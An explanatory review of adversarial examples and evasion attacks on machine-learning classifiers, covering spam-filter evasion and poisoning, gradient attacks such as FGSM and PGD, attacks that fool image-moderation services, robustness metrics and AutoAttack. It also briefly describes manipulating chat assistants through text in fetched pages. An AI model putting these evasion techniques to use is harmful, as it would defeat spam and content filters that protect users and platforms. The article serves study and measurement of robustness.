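# How much accuracy everyday vision and language systems lose to small adversarial changes

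## What adversarial inputs are and which systems face them

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system, such as a photograph or an email, that someone has deliberately changed so that the system gets it wrong but a person would still judge it as before. Researchers call the change a perturbation. It can be a faint pattern spread over every pixel of a picture, or a paragraph of harmless words at the bottom of an advertisement.

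Most of the systems that face adversarial inputs are classifiers, which give each input a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Developers train a classifier by running a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels match the ones people gave to a large collection of examples. Its clean accuracy is the share of new examples it then labels correctly. Nobody has altered these examples to fool the classifier, so high clean accuracy doesn't guarantee high accuracy when someone does. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network that correctly identified 98.63% of handwritten test digits, but only 0.41% under the strongest attack they tried.

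Spam filters of the early 2000s provide a simple example of how such a failure happens. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Words more common in spam therefore get positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights in a message, plus a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can leave the advertisement unchanged and append words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold. The recipient sees the same advertisement with some odd text beneath it.

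An adversarial example is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to a finished model already in use. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, damaging the model itself. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated poisoning in 2008 on SpamBayes, a widely downloaded spam filter, by adding emails containing a whole dictionary to its training mail. The filter learned to treat everyday words as signs of spam. Once 1% of the training messages came from the attacker, it misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it. These messages were so long that, at a 2% share, they held more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

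### From spam filters to image networks

Spammers were evading learned filters before anyone had a theory of such attacks. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on the filter POPFile that he had presented at an MIT conference in 2004. (His "poisoning" includes adding words to a message to get it delivered, which is now called evasion.) In the first attack, spam was padded with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In the second, each message carried a hidden remote image that told the sender when it had arrived, and the sender used a second filter to learn from the successes which words had helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get a spam past the filter. He considered this attack impractical because switching off remote images stops it. The same gap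 between random and guided changes appeared again nine years later in work on images.

Also in 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest mathematically as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the adversary, and a message that gets past the filter earns a reward. The adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if the reward is larger than the penalty. A spammer gains nothing by getting an advertisement through if the changes have left it too garbled to sell anything. The analysis assumed that each player knows the other's parameters. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and gave algorithms for reverse-engineering filters that score messages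 by adding up weights.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on mail that Hotmail users had labelled, then tried to get blocked spam past them by adding words. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam because so many spammers already used them. Words common in news reports or everyday English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages and see whether they were blocked needed only 30 words. Around the same time, spammers moved their text into attached images. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images in random noise.

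Nonlinear models can be evaded too, although some researchers hoped they would hold up better than linear ones like Lowd and Meek's filters, which added up weights. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recall a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion its designers could conceive worked on 0.025% of the files. That attack suited linear models. When Biggio's group built one that followed the classifier's own gradient (the direction in which its score changes fastest), it also worked on nonlinear models.

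Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the same discovery, also in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. By Biggio and Roli's account, they were studying what image networks had learned, not looking for security holes. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its permitted range. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible, and the team found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the day, label a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". They named the altered images adversarial examples.

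Perturbations tailored to a network reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left accuracy at 51%. The tailored perturbations were also partly effective against networks that had played no role in making them. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit tests, the second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of the altered images, depending on the pair of networks. Their paper drew so much attention that many later authors date the field from it. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception because the work on spam came earlier, in 2004.

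### What the attacker knows, and how much may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Anyone who downloads a freely available image model has this knowledge of the model in every product that uses the same file. Researchers run white-box tests mainly to see the worst case.

A black-box attacker has only the access an ordinary user has. A common example is a spammer who opens an account with a mail provider, sends test messages to it and notes which ones land in the junk folder. Some services return a confidence score along with the label, which makes it easier to find an input that fools the system. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows what the system is for, and can guess from that roughly what sort of data its makers trained it on.

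A transfer attack is a black-box attack that uses a substitute model, called a surrogate. The attacker builds or borrows the surrogate, uses full knowledge of it to work out the perturbation, and then tries that perturbation on the real target. A spammer might train a filter on a public archive of mail, find the words that fool it, and use them in real spam. Lowd and Meek got their 150-word result in a similar way, by comparing word frequencies in public English texts with those in a public spam archive, which is very nearly how a naive Bayes filter computes its weights. Transfer gets worse when the surrogate differs from the target in its training data or design. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why classic attacks are hard to mount against commercial services, whose internals outsiders cannot see.

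The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. For a spammer, it can be a number of added words, such as 30. For images, it is usually the most that any single pixel's brightness may change, written ε. Accuracy under attack can't be interpreted without the budget. On the digit network of Hummel and colleagues, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the same attack left accuracy at 93.90% with ε = 0.05 and at 0.41% with ε = 0.30.

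Researchers disagree about how small the change to an input must be for the result to count as an "adversarial example". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the narrow sense, in which the altered picture looks identical to the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a much wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Their reason is that an attacker may need to preserve the content without having to hide the changes. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the protected original, but viewers will tolerate cropped edges or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. The wider definition seems right for assessing what an attacker could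 do to a working product, while the narrow one remains useful for probing how a model behaves near a given input.

### Three kinds of disruptive input

Published robustness figures cover at least three different things, and lumping them together leads to bad comparisons.

Optimised changes come from a search for whatever most reduces a particular model's accuracy. Examples include the altered images that a network classified as ostriches in 2013 and the word list that a spammer refines by sending test messages.

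An adversary can also make fixed changes, applying one simple alteration to every input instead of searching for one that works on each. Alecci and colleagues tested the image-moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google with alterations such as converting a picture to greyscale or inverting its colours, which anyone with a photo editor can do. Colour inversion alone switched the verdict to safe for 6% to 44% of the pornographic images that a service had flagged as unsafe, depending on the company.

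Accidental noise is made up of errors that nobody chose in order to make a system fail. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces and rewordings to standard test questions for language models, because real users write that way. Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model of late 2025, lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from typos alone. That result doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose if an attacker chose the changes deliberately.

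Researchers do not always keep these kinds of change separate. Romanou and colleagues summarise a family of changes by the drop under its most damaging member, so a figure for accidental noise partly reflects the choice an adversary would make. Hummel and colleagues compared their digit results with those of a classifier for spam text messages. Misspellings, extra spaces and a friendly closing line did not get any spam message relabelled as legitimate, and they concluded that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text. But they had optimised the digit attack against the network and fixed the text edits in advance, so the gap may come as much from the type of attack as from the medium.

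### Which systems, and who would gain

Photo and video moderation systems face the most obvious opponents. People upload far more than human moderators could check, so platforms need automatic screening, and anyone who evades it reaches the audience. A pirate streamer gains viewers who pay or watch adverts. Someone trying to humiliate a former partner gains if a compromising picture stays up, but the picture must still clearly show the victim, which limits how much the attacker can distort it. Small companies are exposed too. Alecci and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service is free, which attracts developers who have no moderation staff, and these developers inherit its weaknesses.

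Spammers evade mail filters to make money from advertising or fraud. Attackers can also gain by getting legitimate mail blocked. For example, a firm bidding for a contract would profit if a competitor's offer landed in the customer's spam folder, a case Nelson and colleagues used to motivate their poisoning attack.

Machine translation is harder to classify. Someone who posts threats or scams might benefit if moderators who rely on a translation get a garbled one. But for most users, the realistic source of trouble is their own typing mistakes, so accidental noise is more relevant.

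Many cars read speed-limit signs with a camera and display the limit to the driver. It is hard to identify anyone who would profit from making the software misread a sign. A vandal could alter the sign to cause an error, but could also take it down. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal without a labelling error, research on adversarial examples may not address what matters for that system's security. They also note that hiding a voice-assistant command in an advertisement, such as one to unlock a door, matters only if somebody is in the room to hear it and the device does not answer aloud.

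Chat assistants take in text from their users and, increasingly, from web pages and company documents that other people wrote. A seller could gain from an assistant misreading a damning review, or a rival from a company's support assistant giving customers wrong answers. When an assistant fetches a page itself, often no person reads the source text, so an attacker has less need than a spammer to make the change look natural.

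## How performance loss under attack is measured

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attacker then alters those 900 within some perturbation budget, and the model gets 360 of them wrong. Researchers can report this result in several ways.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | correct before the attack ÷ all inputs | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
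| Robust accuracy | correct after the attack ÷ all inputs | 540 ÷ 1,000 = 54% |
| Absolute drop | clean accuracy − robust accuracy | 36 percentage points |
| Relative drop | absolute drop ÷ clean accuracy | 36 ÷ 90 = 40% |
| Attack success rate | inputs the attack flipped ÷ inputs correct before | 360 ÷ 900 = 40% |

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) connects these measures with an identity: robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). In this example, robust accuracy is 90% × 0.6 = 54%. The identity holds if the attacker leaves alone the images that the model already gets wrong. If the attacker alters those too, the model may get a few right by accident. If it gets 20 of those 100 images right, robust accuracy rises to 56% and the relative drop is about 38%, although the attack success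 rate is still 40%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimated success rates by comparing accuracy on attacked images with accuracy on a substitute set of clean ones. Across 36 models and 19 attacks, the estimates were 3.09 points too low on average, which the paper attributes to such accidental corrections.

### The choice of denominator

Some researchers compute the success rate by dividing by all inputs. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, define it as the share of the whole dataset that the model gets wrong under attack, and *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables, also divides by every input. In the example, this gives 46%, because the 100 images the model got wrong before the attack count as successes. A reader who sees 46% in one paper and 40% in another could easily conclude that the first attack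 was stronger, even though both numbers come from the same experiment.

Calculating the attack success rate only over inputs the model got right before the attack excludes its ordinary errors. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses this version to compare models, because robust accuracy depends on both a model's original accuracy and its resistance to attack. This success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if the model made no errors before the attack.

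The absolute drop in accuracy favours models that have little accuracy to lose. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) uses it to compare language models on original and attacked texts. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image models trained to resist attack, one model falls 12 points, from 44.73% to 32.64%. The top-ranked model falls 20 points, from 93.68% to 73.71%, but it is still right more than twice as often on attacked images. Anyone choosing a model for a product should look at accuracy both with and without attacks, because most of the product's users are not attacking it.

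Papers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. In *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a test set for adversarial patches, a patch succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker intended. A patch that produces a different wrong label lowers robust accuracy without raising the success rate. In *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patches on road signs, an attack succeeds if the model misses the sign or reads it as any wrong type.

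All these figures come from tests in which the attacker can alter every input that matters. Most products receive only a small share of their traffic from adversaries. If attackers alter 1% of it, overall accuracy in the example is 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 54% = 89.64%, which is 0.36 points below the original 90%. On a platform that screens a million images a day, this means 3,600 extra errors on top of 100,000 ordinary ones, and an operator who watches only overall accuracy would probably not notice. Unlike the ordinary errors, which occur on whatever images the model finds hard, the extra errors all occur on images that someone altered to get past the filter.

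### Worst case and average case

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who introduced the *RobustBench* leaderboard, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model labels correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. This is a worst-case measure, because an input counts as lost if any one perturbation succeeds. For natural damage, such as blur, they average accuracy over types of damage and levels of severity, since nobody is picking the most harmful type. An image that the model gets right under four out of five alterations adds 0.8 to an average-case count and nothing to a worst-case count. Romanou and colleagues also include all the wordings of a question, not only the worst, when they measure how much a language model's correctness varies with wording.

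Nobody can compute worst-case accuracy exactly for a large network, because that would mean ruling out every permitted perturbation. Researchers usually run an attack and count the inputs the model still gets right. The result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. A weaker attack misses more of them, which makes the model look more robust.

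Certification methods instead give a lower bound on robust accuracy, by proving for particular inputs that no permitted perturbation can change the label. This bound is often much too low, but it can be tight if the developers trained the model with certification in mind. The RobustBench model with 44.73% clean accuracy has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and attacks have reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points.

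### AutoAttack and today's standard tests

By 2020 researchers had published many defences that later attacks broke. Most of the papers had tested their defences with projected gradient descent (PGD) or weaker versions of it. PGD repeatedly changes the image by a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. If a step takes the total change over the budget, PGD brings the image back within it before the next step.

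Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. The tester may choose a bad step size. The usual measure of error also becomes almost flat when a model is nearly certain of its label, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by a large constant can cause this problem without changing any of its labels. Croce and Hein therefore used a second measure of error, built from ratios of the gaps between scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same constant. One defended model's accuracy was 89.48% under an improved PGD with the usual measure and 0.00% under the same attack with the new one.

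AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each using a different measure of error. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. An image counts as lost if any of the four succeeds. The settings are fixed, so a tester can't weaken the attack by tuning it badly.

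Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. One model for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that needed far more computation. These results are good reason to distrust robustness figures from before 2020 unless someone has since repeated the test with a stronger attack.

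AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The leaderboard's best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and lets each pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Next to the AutoAttack result, RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found by any method. The two numbers are usually the same or close, with exceptions. One model's figure falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the tester adds a transfer attack from the model it builds on. Another model's published robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack, and to 7.40% when testers repeated Square Attack from 30 different starting points.

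That last case led Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues to add a warning. A black-box attack has less information than a white-box one and shouldn't do better. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% after the white-box attacks have finished, those attacks have probably malfunctioned, and the software flags the result as unreliable. The tester then needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. RobustBench also excludes some types of model, such as those that make random choices while classifying, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they aren't robust.

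AutoAttack is best treated as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein proposed. A widely used checklist from 2019 includes further steps, such as running adaptive attacks and checking that each attack has stopped improving. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist sometimes produced poor evaluations. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites both the checklist and AutoAttack as the basis for its own tests.

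Faulty software can weaken a test too. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks under equal conditions and scored each by how closely it matched the best result any of them achieved at each budget. One of the PGD variants from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps came from details like the number of restarts. A developer who picked the wrong library would overestimate a model's robustness and have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

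Some researchers consider the standard test too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors could spot nearly all the images that AutoAttack altered at 8/255, and argues that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair objection for products that include a detector, but it is less relevant to the model alone. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to fool it and the model at once.

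Testing at a single budget can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Some studies therefore plot robust accuracy against the budget, ε, which shows whether the model fails gradually or all at once. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead fix the attack's success rate at 90% and report the smallest distortion that achieves it. For one undefended model, which classified pictures of vegetable seeds, reaching that rate took a tenth as much distortion per pixel at 400 × 400 pixels as at 64 × 64.

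### Checking that the input still means the same

Since an adversarial example must leave a person's judgement unchanged, researchers need some way to check that the correct label has stayed the same.

For images, testers usually choose a pixel limit, ε, small enough that the label should survive any permitted change, and then don't look at the attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined them for the model that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, which the paper's own team had trained. AutoAttack made this model fail on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label those attacked images. An image counted as valid if two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object.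 In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the model.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The researchers also estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of all the attacked images, assuming they would get right the 7,371 that the model had labelled correctly. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only three judges, all from the team that built the model. Still, the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test, and that some of the model's apparent errors are due to damage to the picture. The problem probably matters most for the strongest models, because an attack has to change what a picture shows to fool them.

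Pixel limits also exclude changes that people would hardly notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter many pixel values by more than ε, even though the photograph looks the same. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore call resistance to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient.

Structural similarity scores try to come closer to human vision. The most common, SSIM, compares two images x and y through small windows at matching positions. In each window it computes

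(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ÷ ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)),

where μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance in brightness, σₓᵧ measures how far the two patterns rise and fall together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. SSIM tolerates an even change in brightness better than a pixel limit does. But a slight shift or rotation can still lower it sharply, and because it is an average it can miss a small change that matters. Turning the 3 on a speed-limit sign into an 8 alters few windows in a street scene and leaves the score close to 1.

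Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. Limiting the number of edited words doesn't protect the meaning, since adding "not" is a single edit, and researchers disagree about how often automatic word swaps preserve it. Many studies therefore ask judges whether the meaning has changed. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had a language model check 100 examples of each type of change on each set of questions. Three expert annotators also checked 35 examples for each of the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept everything needed to answer it. This is strong evidence that edits not designed to fool a model preserve the necessary information, but the figure doesn't carry over to optimised attacks, which might well select the rare edits that change the meaning. GPT-4o also wrote the reworded questions and judged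 them alongside human annotators, and a model may be too lenient with its own work.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most studies use few of them. Model judges are cheap, but their errors distort the results. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of an attack's real successes and wrongly counts 20% of its failures as successes. An attack that truly works 30% of the time will then appear to work 0.9 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 41% of the time. Errors also distort comparisons if the judge is more accurate for one system than for another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, even though the two systems differ only in how well the judge scores their outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected for such errors in a comparison of attacks on chat models, and in one case the attack with the highest reported success rate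 had the lowest after correction. Those judges were deciding whether an attack had worked, but a judge of meaning can distort results in the same way.

### Subtracting failures that happen without an attack

Models also fail on some unaltered inputs. Researchers can easily exclude those inputs from a photo collection before an attack, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a current test for language models, compares attack success rates with the failure rate on unaltered prompts. Tests with printed objects often lack such a comparison. Researchers film a scene with an adversarial patch in it and report the share of video frames in which the detector fails, without checking how often it fails in the same scene without the patch.

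Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, pointed a fixed camera at a green vase through a sheet of clear plastic and ran the pictures through YOLOv2, a widely used object detector. The plastic held one of three printed patches that they had optimised to hide vases, a plain white square of the same size, or nothing. They captured 500 frames of each of 20 scenes, which differed in the distance to the vase, the position of the patch and the type of light bulb.

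The detector was unreliable even without a patch. With the vase one inch behind the plastic under LED light, it missed the vase in all 500 frames. Counting failures alone would have given a patch a perfect score for hiding an object that the detector already missed without it. When the researchers added the white square to that scene, the detector found the vase in every frame.

Their score corrects for this by taking the number of detections without a patch in each scene, subtracting the number with the patch, and dividing by the number of frames. They then average the results over all scenes. A patch that hides an otherwise reliably detected vase scores 1, and one that helps the detector gets a negative score. The detection rates below are calculated from their published counts.

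| On the plastic | Detections per 100 frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.7 | 0 |
| Plain white square | 53.6 | 0.241 |
| Patch optimised only to hide that any object is present | 64.2 | 0.135 |
| Patch optimised also against the label "vase" | 35.3 | 0.424 |
| The same, with more training photographs | 24.1 | 0.536 |

One of the optimised patches was less effective than blank paper. Even for the best patch, the raw miss rate overstates the pattern's effect. The detector missed the vase in about 76 of every 100 frames, but it would have missed it in 22 of those with nothing in the way, and covering part of the view with white paper accounts for roughly another 24. The printed pattern therefore accounts for about 30, well under half of the misses. Readers can't separate these effects if a study reports results for neither a bare scene nor a plain patch.

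The corrected score also has a denominator problem. The detector found the vase in only 77.7% of frames to begin with, so a perfect patch would have scored 0.777. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledge that a low score can result from a poor detector as well as a poor patch. In one scene, the detector often found the vase twice in the same frame, and they counted both detections against the patch that scored 0.424. Counting each frame once would raise its score to about 0.47.

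The experiment used only one vase and one detector, and the results varied so much from scene to scene that none of the patches' scores differed significantly from zero. It therefore doesn't show how well patches work in general. It still supports using a baseline, because the counts clearly show that the detector made errors on the bare scene. A share of frames, corrected or not, also doesn't show whether a car that films a sign continuously as it drives past would end up displaying the wrong speed limit.

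## Image classifiers and small pixel changes

Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue brightness values, so one picture is a list of 150,528 numbers. Trying changes at random would take an attacker impractically long. Gradient attacks avoid this random search with a calculation that developers also use to train the classifier.

### From one gradient to an attack

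Training uses a measure of how wrong the classifier is on a given picture, called the loss and written L. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the model gives "panda" a probability of 90% for a picture of a panda, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 1%, the loss is 4.6. The training procedure calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss. The list of these effects is called the gradient. The procedure then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

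An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇L. It tells the attacker, for each of the 150,528 numbers, whether making it larger would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

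Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and sign(∇L) is +1 where increasing a pixel value would raise the loss and −1 where it would lower it. Every value moves by the full ε, even where the gradient is tiny, because the limit applies to each value separately and moving one less would not let another move more. In the best-known example, the method shifted each value in a photograph of a panda by about one brightness level, out of the 256 that an ordinary image file can store. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

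To get a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label instead and subtracts the step, which makes the chosen label more likely. Researchers call this a targeted attack, as opposed to an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success.

A single step is only a good guess if the gradient stays roughly the same across the whole budget. In a deep network it often doesn't, which is why projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of its small steps:

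xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε, and Π projects the result back into the budget. For example, if a pixel has brightness 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2, four upward steps bring the pixel to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the pixel can come down again, which can't happen in a single-step attack. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and testers often repeat it from several starting points.

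The extra steps make the attack much more successful. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) compared a single-step attack with ten-step PGD on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Both attacks had a budget of 16/255 and targeted a specific wrong label. With the easiest label for each picture, the single-step attack succeeded on 32.4% of pictures and PGD on 99.9%. With the hardest label, the rates were 0% and 78.4%.

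### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the attacks with a linear model, which computes a score by multiplying each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results. If an attacker changes each pixel value by ηᵢ, the score changes by the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. The attacker can make every product positive by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights.

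Suppose that all 150,528 weights have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that each pixel value may move by 2/255, or about 0.0078. One pixel then contributes 0.01 × 0.0078 = 0.000078, which is negligible. Together, the pixels contribute

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, as in logistic regression, this changes the odds by a factor of more than 130,000. A picture that the model had given a 99% probability of being a panda would then get a probability below 0.1%.

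With random signs, about half of the products are positive and half are negative, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03.

The crafted change is 388 times as effective as the random one, although both move every pixel by the same amount. People find the result surprising because most of the disturbances they know from everyday life, such as grain in a photograph, are random.

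The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it grows with picture size, which helps the attacker. This fits the result of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, whose seed classifier failed with much less distortion per pixel at higher resolution. A real model's weights may not stay the same size as the picture grows, so the linear sum predicts the direction of the effect better than its magnitude.

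For a truly linear model, the single step is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Another experiment supported the distinction between crafted and random changes. Two networks trained on digits with random noise, which changed each pixel by at most as much as the attack did, still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

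The linear explanation cannot be complete, since ten small steps would work no better than one large step if networks were linear throughout. It also doesn't explain what the weights respond to. The direction that fools a network could be an accident of training, unrelated to real pandas or gibbons, or it could carry information about them that people don't see.

### Real but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defended the second possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture.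 A useful feature that is not robust is fragile. It helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it favor the wrong label.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so a faint texture that distinguishes cats from dogs is as useful as the shape of the ears. On this view, relying on the texture is not a mistake, and it counts as a flaw only because people can't see the texture.

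Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that are useful for classifying normal photographs. They took a picture of, say, a dog, chose another label at random, such as "cat", added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the picture as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this with the whole collection, so to a person every picture still looked like its original subject and the new labels seemed unrelated. A new network trained only on these pictures nevertheless achieved good accuracy on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that help identify real cats.

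This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations are meaningless directions in a large space, and it suggests why attacks transfer from one model to another. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn similar fragile features, so a change that reverses those features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to have found the only cause, and they mention adversarial examples that another researcher had built without using any such features.

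In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to contain only the features used by a network that had been trained on attacked pictures (adversarial training). An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt pictures was considerably more robust than one trained on the originals.

Later work has weakened parts of this account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether fragile features remain useful when a network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise from it. They trained networks on pictures containing only one type of feature and compared the results with training on full pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features preserved at least 79% of the original accuracy under all four training methods, while fragile features preserved only 31% under the least favourable one.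 Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training and carry little information about the objects themselves. They also used AutoAttack on networks trained on the "robust" pictures and found limited robustness. This result undermines the second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues more than the first, because in the first a network did learn to classify real photographs from perturbations alone.

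A more recent explanation is that networks store features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This lets a layer with 20 internal units represent more than 20 features if only a few occur at a time, but each active feature slightly activates the ones it overlaps with. On ordinary pictures this leakage is small. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features that all leak in the same direction, which adds up to a strong false signal. The sum works like the one over pixels, with features in place of pixel values.

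Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to attack when they represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, an indirect measure suggested that more robust versions had less superposition. Nobody yet has a method for directly changing the amount of superposition in a real network, so the evidence that it causes the weakness there is incomplete.

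*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap between them. In an artificial dataset where the fragile features were chosen in advance, the network dropped exactly those. The explanations now look more like parts of one account. Fragile, overlapping features let an attacker produce many small effects, which become large when summed over many dimensions. How much each factor contributes in a large modern network is still unknown.

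### Undefended classifiers

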